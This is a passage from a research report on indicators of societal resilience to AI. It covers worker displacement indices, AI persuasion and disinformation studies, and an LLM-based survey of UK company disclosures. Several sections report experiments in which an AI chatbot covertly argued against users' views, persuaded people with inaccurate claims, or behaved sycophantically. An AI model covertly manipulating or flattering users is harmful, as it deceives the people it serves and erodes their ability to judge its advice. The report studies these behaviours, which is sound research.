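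*Age* is the share of workers aged 55 or over, and a higher share lowers the score. American workers aged 55–64 who lost their jobs were 16 percentage points less likely to find new ones than those aged 35–44. The evidence on young workers is mixed, and one recent study found that the youngest and oldest workers lose the most.

Manning and Aguirre cap extreme values, convert each component to standard deviations from the average, and take the mean of the four with equal weights. They then rank occupations by percentile, so a score of 75% means that the average worker in an occupation has more capacity than 75% of American workers. These scores have the same baseline problem as the Australian trial, since they would hardly change if every worker's savings halved.

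### Who combines high exposure with low capacity

Exposure and capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for capacity, compared with about 9 million if the two measures were unrelated.

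| Occupation | Exposure | Capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23% | 831,000 |
| Receptionists | 58% | 30% | 965,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29% | 53,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97% | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99% | 341,000 |
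| Marketing managers | 60% | 100% | 385,000 |

*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 86% of the 6.1 million workers are women. The first three occupations in the table make up more than 80% of the group, so the total is sensitive to small changes in method. Office clerks score only three points below the cut-off, and moving them above it would shrink the group to 3.6 million. Moving the cut-off to 30% would add receptionists and a few others, raising the total to about 7.4 million. The finding that clerical workers are worst placed is more robust, since it held when Manning and Aguirre built the index in other ways.

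The group's share of local employment is highest in college towns and state capitals, which have many administrative jobs. But the share is between 3.1% and 5.2% in 90% of areas, so a government that helped only the worst-affected towns would miss most of these workers.

The positive correlation between exposure and capacity depends heavily on savings. Judging by the published correlations between the components, an index without savings would correlate with exposure at only about 0.3. In *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, a comment on an earlier draft, Northwestern University finance professor Papanikolaou (2025) suggested also trying a version of the index that counts housing, the main form of saving for many households. Papanikolaou would also set the weights from evidence on how much each characteristic protects workers.

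A more serious difficulty is that well-paid workers have more pay to lose. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for those who had not finished high school, although a Swedish study found that education reduced losses. Papanikolaou describes research finding that, between 1980 and 2010, new technology raised demand for some occupations but cut the earnings of people already in them, especially older and relatively well-paid workers. A financial analyst with a capacity score of 99% may never earn as much again after losing a job, even if they can probably pay the mortgage for a year.

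### The Global Labour Resilience Index

The closest cross-country counterpart is the Global Labour Resilience Index. Whiteshield's *Global Labour Resilience Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 120 countries with 72 indicators and ranks the United States first, followed by Germany and Singapore. Whiteshield, a consultancy that advises on public policy and AI economics, funded and developed the 2026 edition itself. The previous edition, *Global Labour Resilience Index Report 2025* (2025), covers 118 countries and lists Google as its "main partner".

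A third of the score covers slow-changing conditions such as demography, export concentration and the quality of institutions. The other two-thirds cover the ability to absorb a shock, create new jobs afterwards, and transform the labour market in the longer run. AI-specific indicators get a third of the weight within those two-thirds. Whiteshield bases that weight on a survey in which 36% of desk workers said they used AI, but the share of people who use a technology doesn't show how much it helps a country absorb job losses.

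The index counts AI adoption as resilience, on the grounds that firms and workers who welcome AI will be more willing to retrain. For a country with complete data, unemployment insurance coverage makes up about 0.6% of the total score, the number of industrial robots relative to the workforce about 1.9%, and people's views on how AI will affect society about 3.7%. A country could therefore raise its score more through public optimism about AI than by insuring its workers against losing their jobs to it. Robots and AI adoption also indicate exposure, so an index that rewards them will tend to favour the countries where AI could displace workers soonest. Google, a partner on the index, sells AI and has an interest in how such indices treat adoption, though the partnership does not prove that Google influenced these choices.

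Whiteshield also ran a version that replaced the AI indicators with trade indicators. The United States fell from first to sixth, which shows that a country's resilience depends on the shock it faces.

A government can use the American occupation scores to decide which workers to help first. The scores can't show how much unemployment insurance or public retraining matters, because they include neither and cover only one country. The Global Labour Resilience Index does compare countries with different institutions, but its national averages hide vulnerable occupations such as secretaries. The United States can rank first and still have 6.1 million highly exposed workers with little to fall back on. Scoring the same occupations in several countries would combine the two approaches, and could show whether a German secretary is better protected than an American one with the same savings.

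### Unemployment insurance and retraining as indicators

Research on past job losses gives some idea of what to expect from unemployment insurance. In Austria, nine extra weeks of benefits raised wages in the next job by 0.5%, while longer benefits in Germany lowered them, according to the studies Manning and Aguirre cite. Levy Yeyati (2026) notes in *Too fast to adjust* that extensions in the United States kept people from leaving the labour force but had little effect on whether they found work. An assessor should therefore expect good insurance to reduce hardship and keep people looking for work, but not to lead to better jobs. Coverage alone is also not enough, because a scheme can cover everyone and still pay too little to live on, or have too few staff when claims triple.

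Spending on retraining is a weaker indicator because results vary so much. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) examined the main federal programme and found that success depended on factors including a person's previous occupation, local labour market and age. Apprenticeships and other employer-led programmes were most strongly associated with good outcomes. The study concludes that the American system may be poorly suited to technological transitions, though its evidence comes from computerisation rather than AI.

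### Job losses and hiring in 2026

AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by late 2026. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, counted 692,510 announced job cuts from January to November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Employers blamed AI for 28% of November's cuts, or about 21,000 jobs (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). In October they blamed it for only about 1,200 (Wilkins, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, 2026). A count that jumps this much depends on a few large announcements, and it is accurate only if employers give the true reason.

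Payroll records are better evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data on millions of workers through June 2026 and found no widespread displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The cause is still disputed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the decline in these jobs began before the technology spread.

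Employers have mainly cut back on hiring young workers. If AI is the cause, the capacity scores leave out the people it has affected most so far, because someone who never gets a first job does not count as displaced. A young workforce even counts as a strength in the scores.

Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) reports findings from the investment bank Goldman Sachs that come closest to testing the scores. People who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took roughly a month longer than other displaced workers to find new ones, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The extra time they needed to return to full-time work was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people.

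The age gap supports one component of the score. Goldman's research on technology layoffs since 1979 supports others. It found that younger, college-educated and urban workers had cumulative earnings losses about half as large as those of other workers displaced by technology.

The overall result is harder to reconcile with Manning and Aguirre's. If exposed workers have more capacity on average, they should find work at least as soon as other displaced workers. Savings may explain some of the delay, since people who can afford to search longer often do, but a higher chance of still being unemployed after a year looks more like a shortage of suitable jobs. Employers may also have laid off mainly those exposed workers who have low capacity, such as clerks. Comparing displaced secretaries with displaced analysts would help settle this, but Goldman thought it too early to assess differences by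 education or place.

### When many occupations shrink at once

The main limit of these scores is that they rest largely on evidence from layoffs in particular firms, trades or places. A secretary who loses her job when one insurer closes can apply to another. If AI takes over the same work at every insurer, law firm and hospital, the jobs most like her old one disappear too. Manning and colleagues acknowledge this and say the index may be most informative "when displacement is relatively isolated".

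The formula for transferability makes the problem clear:

transferability = Σ (jobs × similarity × growth factor) ÷ Σ (jobs × growth factor)

The sums run over all occupations a worker might move to, and the growth factor is 1 plus the projected growth rate. In an invented example, a secretary could move to two occupations, each with a million jobs and no projected growth. One has a similarity of 0.9 and the other 0.5, so her score is 0.7. If AI then halves employment in both, her score is still 0.7, because the formula averages similarity across the jobs that exist, regardless of how many there are.

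Savings and unemployment insurance would still help in such a shock, at least until they ran out. Transferable skills and a dense local job market would help much less, since both work by making it easier to move to other jobs. Workers who did change occupations could also crowd the ones they entered. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerks moving into child care, which has low exposure to AI but could not absorb large numbers of new workers without changing conditions for everyone already there.

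Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella and the Inter-American Development Bank, modelled what happens when displaced workers have to share limited retraining capacity. AI eventually automates the same amount of work in both of the main scenarios, but adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in one and 4.4 years in the other. Retraining follows this rule:

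workers who finish per year = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here *U* is the number of displaced workers still retraining or looking for work, *ρ* is the rate at which each would finish if there were no queue, and *Z* is the most workers the system can handle in a year. When the queue is short, everyone finishes at the normal rate. When *ρU* is three times *Z*, the system runs at 95% of its maximum, but each worker finishes at only about a third of the normal rate.

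Levy Yeyati sets annual retraining capacity, *Z*, at 2.6% of the workforce, equal to the peak rate of displacement under slow adoption. Under fast adoption, the peak is more than three times as high. The queue for retraining lengthens, and those who finish enter their new jobs at the same time, which lowers wages there. More people give up and move to disability benefits or retirement, and the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26%. These figures depend on the assumed adoption speeds and retraining capacity, so they are not a forecast. They do suggest that comparing the number of people a country could retrain in a year with the number it might need to retrain is a better indicator than its retraining budget.

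Even slow adoption could produce a sudden wave of layoffs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman expects AI to displace about one in 11 workers and finds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. Displaced workers would then be looking for jobs when few employers were hiring.

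## Informational capacity: what surveys and experiments show

*Informational capacity* is a society's ability to find out what is true and act on it when AI can easily produce persuasive or false content. Someone who has just lost a job, or whose bank is under attack, needs to know what has happened and where to get help. Most of the proposed indicators come from research on online disinformation (false content spread on purpose), and much of that research predates the wide use of chatbots.

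| Indicator | Why it might help | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in news media | People listen to corrections | The outlets they trust may be unreliable |
| Public-service media | Most people see the same professional news | The government may control the broadcaster |
| Low polarisation | Fewer people accept a story because it hurts the other side | Protests against censorship can look like polarisation |
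| Media literacy | People check claims before believing them | Many measures capture schooling instead |
| Fact-checking | Journalists expose false claims | Partisans may distrust the fact-checkers |
| Labels on the origin of content | Readers learn that AI made an image | AI-made content can be true, and human-made content false |
| Reach of official warnings | People hear of a danger in time | They may not believe the warning or be able to act on it |

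### The Humprecht framework

In *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020) proposed a way to compare countries' resilience, which several later studies have tested or extended. The paper treats resilience as a feature of a whole country. In a resilient country, false content reaches few people, and those who see it tend not to pass it on.

Seven conditions should affect how well a society resists false stories. Two are political: populist communication, measured from election results and leaders' speeches, and polarisation, which experts rate. Three concern the media: trust in news, the strength of public broadcasters, and the audience share of the most popular outlets, since people who follow the same news are more likely to see a correction. The last two are economic: the use of social media for news and the number of people online, because a large market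 makes false stories more profitable.

Humprecht and colleagues collected data on 18 Western democracies and grouped countries with similar profiles. Twelve countries, in northern and western Europe plus Canada, formed a resilient group. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a more polarised and less resilient group. The United States was the most vulnerable and formed its own group, with a very large advertising market, weak public broadcasting and low trust in news. The UK was in the resilient group, although the researchers describe disinformation as a major problem in the Brexit campaign.

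The seven conditions explained 83% of the variation between countries in how many people said they had come across completely made-up stories in the past week. With only 18 countries, though, seven columns of random numbers would explain about 41% on average before any statistical correction. Two of the conditions also had the opposite relationship to the one expected. Other things being equal, more people reported made-up stories in less polarised countries and in countries where audiences shared the same outlets.

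The bigger problem is that the outcome was people's own reports of seeing made-up stories. Humprecht and colleagues acknowledge that people who believe a false story will not report having seen one. The trust figures also come from the same survey, and someone who thinks journalists lie will probably report both low trust and plenty of made-up news. When the researchers instead used experts' ratings of disinformation by governments and parties as the outcome, the conditions explained 40% of the variation. Trust in news no longer made a significant difference, and only populism and social media use did.

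*Complicating the Resilience Model* (Boulianne, Tenove and Buffie, 2022) tested the framework on individuals, using a 2021 survey of 6,068 people in the United States, the UK, France and Canada. People who used public broadcasters were no more resilient than others. In every country except Canada, people who trusted the national news more were more likely to say they had shared misinformation, with odds about 25% higher for each step on a five-step scale. Following news organisations on social media was more consistently associated with low resilience. Boulianne and colleagues report that an earlier six-country survey by Humprecht's team also found social media use to be the only consistent predictor. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes toward Democracy* (Humprecht, 2025) found that trust in news media played only a secondary role in people's willingness to spread disinformation.

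These results do not show that trusting the news does harm. Respondents reported whether they had ever shared misinformation, even by accident, and only those who later learned that a story was false could say yes. Respondents also counted as less resilient if they had heard of certain false stories, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause sterilisation, whether or not they believed them. A regular news viewer may well have heard that claim in a report debunking it.

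### Two published indices

*The Media Literacy Index 2026*, from Open Society Institute – Sofia, scores 41 European countries from 0 to 100. Education makes up 45% of the score, media freedom 40%, trust in other people 10%, and online political participation 5%. Denmark, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands share the top score of 71, and Kosovo comes last with 16.

The Media Literacy Index combines what its publisher describes as predictors of media literacy, and does not measure media literacy itself. The largest component, at 30%, is the PISA reading test. PISA tests 15-year-olds, so older voters' skills hardly affect the score. Reading ability probably helps people judge what they read, but the index does not test whether anyone can tell a true story from a false one.

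An expanded edition of the Media Literacy Index, covering 47 countries, ranks the United States 18th, in the same group as Germany and the UK and ahead of Spain and Italy. Humprecht and colleagues had found it the most vulnerable to disinformation of the 18 countries they studied. The data are several years apart, but the choice of indicators probably explains most of the difference. The index gives heavy weight to reading skills, which are strong among American teenagers, and leaves out polarisation and market size.

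Open Society Institute – Sofia compares the index scores with two sets of survey answers. In countries with higher scores, people tend to worry more that Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatens their own country, and they avoid the news less. Georgia scores near the bottom, but people there are very worried about Russia, which has occupied part of the country since 2008. Neither comparison shows whether people believed something false.

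Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Resilience Index* covers climate-related disasters and other shocks. It is mainly relevant to the second half of informational capacity, acting on what one knows. Its four dimensions are individual, household, community and society. For the individual dimension, interviewers ask about education and whether people think they could do anything to protect themselves or their family in a disaster. For the household dimension, they ask whether the household has a plan and how long it could cover its basic needs if it lost all its income. The 2026 edition uses answers from 2025.

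These questions are useful for judging whether an official warning would help. A family accurately warned to leave town within an hour may still stay if it has no plan and no money. A household with a year's savings and a good flood plan could easily believe a fake evacuation order.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

The strongest evidence that AI can change minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

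The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap only slightly. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did, probably because it could then make only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. In another experiment, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by about three times as much as professional canvassers did, relative to a control group that chatted about something else.

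People were very bad at noticing when a persuader was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for groups in which the AI had less of an advantage over human persuaders. The AI's lead was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). People's initial opinion also made a significant difference, but none of the other demographic, political and psychological characteristics tested did. Because this analysis compares AI with human persuaders, it would not identify a group that resisted both equally well.

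The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

A paid conversation about politics is unusual, however, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to daily life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

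The open conversation shifted opinion on basic income by the equivalent of 21 percentage points in a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A broader three-question scale did show a small effect from the covert argument.

Most of the difference seems to come from how rarely and briefly the chatbot brought up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that comes up easily and added features to encourage talk about the economy. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the message. For those who did, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. In a separate test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot and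 gave some of them a slanted version without telling them. The slant moved opinion about five times as much as eight weeks of covert argument on basic income had.

The small effect in daily use is therefore weak evidence that Americans resist AI persuasion well. It mainly shows that they seldom discussed politics with the chatbot. A country's exposure depends on how often its people have such discussions, which neither the Humprecht framework nor the Media Literacy Index measures. AI developers could supply that figure. According to Anthropic data cited by Velez and colleagues, about 5.75% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote.

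Trust in AI probably makes people easier for it to persuade. In the covert group, the effect was larger among people who had trusted the platform beforehand, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *Just the Facts* (2026) provides clearer evidence. It pooled three experiments with 2,594 people in which an AI tried to talk some of them out of a conspiracy theory. For each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, belief fell by about two more points on a 100-point scale. In these experiments, people who trusted AI more ended up with more accurate beliefs, but the same openness would presumably hurt them if the AI were promoting the conspiracy theory.

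### Warnings, lessons and labels

A short warning can make people harder for AI to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to an AI instructed to change their minds on a political topic. Some first read that such systems can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%. Telling people which side the AI would argue for gave no detectable extra protection. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in generative AI.

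The AI in these experiments was always trying to persuade, so the results cannot show whether the warning would also make people discount an honest adviser. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation. A company that secretly slanted its chatbot would have no reason to display one, so schools or broadcasters would have to deliver it beforehand, and its effect might wear off before people used the chatbot.

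*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic AI, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. A banner explaining this made them trust the system slightly less but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. By contrast, Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced the AI's influence without changing trust much. A national survey of trust in AI would therefore have missed the benefit of their warning and exaggerated the benefit of the banner.

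Lessons can also help people spot deepfakes, which are realistic images made with AI. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), people scored about 61% on deepfakes without a lesson, 69% after a written lesson and 74% after a visual one. The lessons did not appear to make people more suspicious of real photographs, but the statistical test was inconclusive, so some loss of trust is possible. The lessons may also become outdated as image generators improve.

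Labels that identify AI-made content have clearer side effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labels in social media feeds, describes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-made images. But people became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. Warnings on disputed stories can have a similar effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research in which people found stories without a warning more credible when other stories carried one, even after the researchers explained the policy.

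Labelling content as AI-made may not make it less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a representative sample of UK adults, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited wider effects, for example on support for the policy the content promoted. A country that requires labels on all AI-made content would score well on an indicator of labelling, but this evidence gives little reason to expect its citizens to be much harder to mislead.

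### When trust protects people

Trust is useful when the source deserves it and harmful when the source lies. People who trust an honest broadcaster are more likely to act on its flood warning, and COVID-19 infections tended to be lower in countries where people trusted their government and one another.

Counting trust in news as resilience can be misleading when the media are under political control. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* applied the Humprecht framework to Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia. Poland had the highest trust in news of the four, which raised its score, even though its governing party had taken over the state broadcaster and many on the left regarded it as a propaganda channel. The study concludes that trust in politically controlled media should count as lower resilience, and it adds measures of political control and the strength of civil society.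 With these measures included, Hungary ranks as the least resilient of the four.

The number of people who share a news source is ambiguous in the same way. About 60% of Hungarians got news from RTL Klub, a foreign-funded channel that stressed its independence from the government. A large shared audience probably protected people there, but it would have done the opposite if they had all been watching the state broadcaster. *Beyond online disinformation* (Dragomir, Rúas-Araújo and Horowitz) points out that traditional outlets in many European countries spread disinformation, often under government direction.

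Trust surveys can also miss manipulation while it is happening. Velez and colleagues found that after eight weeks, people whose chatbot had been secretly arguing against them trusted it about as much as the control group did. They were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it, so questions about bias would have been more informative than questions about trust.

A better indicator would show how well people's trust matches the facts. Suppose researchers show people a mix of true and false stories, and people in one country believe 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, while people in a second country believe 70% and 20%. A trust survey would probably rank the first country higher. But the gap between belief in true and false stories is 30 points in the first country and 50 in the second, so people in the second are better at telling them apart. Researchers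 should report the two percentages as well as the gap, because a country where people believe few true stories will struggle to get people to act on a warning.

Country scores can support claims about conditions, such as how free the press is or how well teenagers read, but they do not yet show that people in Denmark (71 on the Media Literacy Index) would resist an AI persuader better than people in Bulgaria (32). The two persuasion experiments took place in the UK and the United States, so they cannot be used to check this ranking. Researchers could start by running the same persuasive conversation in Denmark and Bulgaria, once with accurate claims and once with false ones, and comparing how far opinion moves.

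## What company documents reveal about resilience

Private firms run a large part of a country's *critical infrastructure*, meaning essential services such as energy, water and communications, so much of the information about its resilience is inside companies. Surveys of the public can't show, for example, whether a power company could keep running if its AI supplier failed. The UK's Cabinet Office told Parliament in written evidence that this infrastructure spans the private and public sectors. PwC's *connecting for continuity in crisis*, a report for the National Preparedness Commission, argues that businesses and government need to tell each other much more about the threats they face.

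Few statistics measure how far these firms depend on AI. Computer Weekly reports that 36% of organisations used AI to automate their response to cyber incidents, according to a 2026 survey of 600 security professionals by the security firm Bridewell. The figure doesn't show what would happen if the AI stopped working, and Bridewell has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security services to infrastructure companies.

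Annual reports are a possible alternative. British law requires companies to describe their principal risks in them. The board is accountable for the contents, and auditors confirm that the description of the business is consistent with the financial statements. The format also changes little from year to year, so a researcher can compare many companies fairly easily.

### How the AI Risk Observatory works

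Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, tested whether a language model could extract useful information from these reports. They collected 9,821 annual reports, dated from 2020 to early 2026, from 1,362 companies, which is most of the UK-incorporated companies listed on the London and Aquis stock exchanges. The percentages below are shares of documents, and some companies filed the same report in several forms, but counting each company once hardly changes the main results for 2025.

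A keyword search found passages with terms such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT", along with two paragraphs on either side. This produced 24,189 passages, which Google's Gemini 3 Flash classified in two stages. In the first, it recorded whether a passage described the company's own use of AI, a risk from AI, an AI supplier, harm that AI had already caused, or AI only in general terms. It also removed false matches, such as water companies using "ML" to mean megalitres.

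In the second stage, the model sorted the risks into ten categories, such as cybersecurity and workforce impacts, and rated how substantive each passage was. A statement that AI may affect the business is boilerplate, because almost any company could say it. A statement that AI regulation may affect the company's compliance obligations is moderate, because it identifies a kind of risk but gives no response. A substantive passage explains how the harm could arise and gives a concrete response, such as a £5 million budget to bring three AI systems into line with EU law by a set date.

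### More mentions, little detail

| Year | Reports | Describe using AI | Mention a risk from AI | Rated substantive on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,007 | 13.8% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 1,328 | 20.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 1,853 | 22.5% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 1,905 | 25.8% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 1,828 | 36.8% | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 1,561 | 45.2% | 41.2% | 4.3% |

Mentions of AI risk rose most in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after the release of ChatGPT. Of the 339 reports from 2026 that Jaworski and Sutton had by April, 66.4% mentioned it.

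American companies show almost the same rise. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual filings and found that the share mentioning AI in the section on risks grew from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. They counted keywords in that section and did not check whether each passage described AI as a source of risk. Since the two studies used different methods in different countries, a quirk of either method is unlikely to explain the rise.

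Detailed disclosure is still rare. Of the 643 British reports that mentioned a risk from AI in 2025, the model rated 10% substantive, 79% moderate and 11% boilerplate. The substantive share has stayed near 10% since 2023, so although many more companies now mention AI risk, the level of detail is about the same.

The 4.3% figure probably makes the reports look somewhat worse than they are. Each report receives the most common rating among its risk passages, so a report with one substantive passage and three moderate ones counts as moderate. The share of reports with at least one substantive passage must be higher.

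Jaworski and Sutton suggest that boards may be vague because they don't know enough to be specific, because they mention AI mainly to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it, or because details could expose the company to lawsuits. A change in the UK Corporate Governance Code may help distinguish between these explanations. For financial years starting from January 2026, boards that apply the code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked. If the reports quickly become more specific, many boards probably had the information already.

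The data on suppliers may be more useful for resilience, because the failure of one large AI supplier could disrupt many companies at once. The Australian trial of SCAF did not measure this risk. In 2025, 98 reports named Microsoft as an AI supplier, 47 named Google, 42 named Amazon and 38 named OpenAI. But fewer than a third of the reports that mentioned AI gave any information about a supplier, and 65 referred to one without naming it. The counts therefore can't show how much companies depend on the same few suppliers.

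### Differences between sectors

The table gives the 2025 results for infrastructure sectors, leaving out civil nuclear power, which had only three reports.

| Sector | Reports | Describe using AI | Mention a risk from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 23 | 78% | 61% |
| Communications | 29 | 79% | 52% |
| Chemicals | 24 | 54% | 50% |
| Water | 17 | 53% | 47% |
| Finance | 657 | 45% | 47% |
| Defence | 22 | 50% | 41% |
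| Food | 70 | 43% | 40% |
| Transport | 67 | 57% | 39% |
| Health | 100 | 38% | 37% |
| Energy | 140 | 21% | 20% |
| Data infrastructure | 20 | 55% | 10% |

Energy companies rarely mention AI risk, but they also rarely describe using AI, so they may have less to report. That explanation fits data infrastructure companies less well, because more than half of their 20 reports describe using AI, yet 18 mention no risk from it. This would be worrying if it held in a larger sample, because other sectors rely on these companies. With only 20 reports, though, a few companies could change the result.

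The 47% figure for finance is misleading for a different reason. Of the 461 finance companies, 292 are investment funds, so the figure is weak evidence of whether banks could keep payments running during an AI failure. The data also leave out infrastructure owned by the state or by unlisted companies.

The gap between large and small companies in reporting AI risks is wider than most gaps between sectors. On the London Stock Exchange's Main Market, 57.8% of reports mentioned a risk from AI in 2025, compared with 6.4% on AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies, even though 30.4% of AIM reports describe using AI. AIM has lighter governance rules, which probably explains part of the difference. A sector with many small companies could therefore look complacent about AI when its members are mostly following lighter rules.

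### How far to trust the classifier

Jaworski and Sutton checked the model against 474 passages that a human annotator had labelled in 30 reports by 15 companies. The model found about 98 of the 101 passages the annotator considered to be about AI risk, a *recall* of 0.97. It also wrongly labelled about 22 other passages as risk, so 82% of its risk labels were correct, a *precision* of 0.82. For the use of AI, recall was also 0.97 but precision was only 0.57, so more than four in ten of those labels were wrong.

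The model tends to over-detect AI use, so the shares of reports that describe it are probably too high. The keyword search has the opposite effect because it misses reports that refer to AI only by terms such as "intelligent systems". Those reports never reach the model, and the recall figures don't count them as misses. All the annotated passages came from large companies' reports from 2023 and 2024, so the model's accuracy on reports from the smaller companies on AIM is unknown.

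Agreement on the ten risk categories was much weaker, at 0.33. This figure is the average overlap between two sets of labels, which is the number of labels they share divided by the number that appear in either. If the annotator chose only cybersecurity and the model chose cybersecurity, regulation and reputation, the overlap would be one in three, or 0.33. Jaworski and Sutton think that much of the gap arose this way and that many of the model's extra labels were valid. They had told the model to include even weakly supported categories.

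With only one annotator, we can't tell whether the model is bad at this task or whether two people would disagree just as often. The researchers also reviewed each disagreement after seeing the model's answer, so the annotator's labels were not fully independent of the model. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had two people label 444 sentences separately, and the two agreed on 82% to 95.5% of them, depending on the category. But they used four broad categories, which are easier to agree on than ten.

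The accuracy figures also may not apply exactly to the published results. In the 474 test passages, the model flagged harm 40 times and was wrong every time, yet it flagged harm only nine times in the full set of 24,189 passages. Jaworski and Sutton do not explain the difference, but they may have changed the model's instructions or settings between the test and the full run.

The evidence shows that mentions of AI risk rose steeply, since errors of this size could hardly account for a rise from 2.8% to 41.2%. It is too weak to rank the leading categories in 2025, when competition appeared in 27.4% of reports, cybersecurity in 25.7% and operational failures in 24.2%. The ratings for substance are harder to judge because Jaworski and Sutton give no figures comparing them with a human reader's. The broad finding that most disclosure lacks detail is plausible, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues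 also found a lot of generic language, but the exact figure of 4.3% is less certain.

### Incidents that companies leave out

The model labelled a passage as harm in only seven of the 9,821 reports. The researchers read these passages and found real incidents in four of the seven. These counts show very little about how often AI causes harm, because companies seldom report such incidents to investors.

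*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) checked whether 307 publicly recorded AI incidents involving 21 American listed companies appeared in each company's filings over the following 12 months. The filings identified four of the incidents and reported a legal consequence of three more. For 278 others, they contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they contained nothing relevant. The incidents that appeared had mostly affected the company's accounts or led to formal legal action. One, at General Motors' driverless-car business, Cruise, had a reported cost of about $478 million.

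A filing that doesn't mention AI risks is especially hard to interpret when the company uses AI but does not make it. Allmendinger and colleagues matched AI incidents with American company filings. They found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for 58% of incidents in which they had supplied the AI system, but for 24% of those in which they had only used someone else's. Most water and energy companies presumably only use AI systems made by others.

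A mention of AI risk is also an ambiguous indicator. It could mean that the board understands the danger, which is good for resilience, or that the company is heavily exposed. Mentions may also become less informative, because they won't distinguish one company from another if nearly every annual report soon includes one. Something similar happened with cybersecurity. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' disclosures of cyber risk were once associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the American securities regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies then disclosed the risk regardless of their exposure.

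### A company version of SCAF

Annual reports mostly concern risks to the company, and a company can manage those well while leaving society worse off. Simons and colleagues give the example of a tobacco firm that does well in recessions. In their version of SCAF, they therefore reverse the original question and ask how a company adds to or reduces a society's ability to withstand harm from AI.

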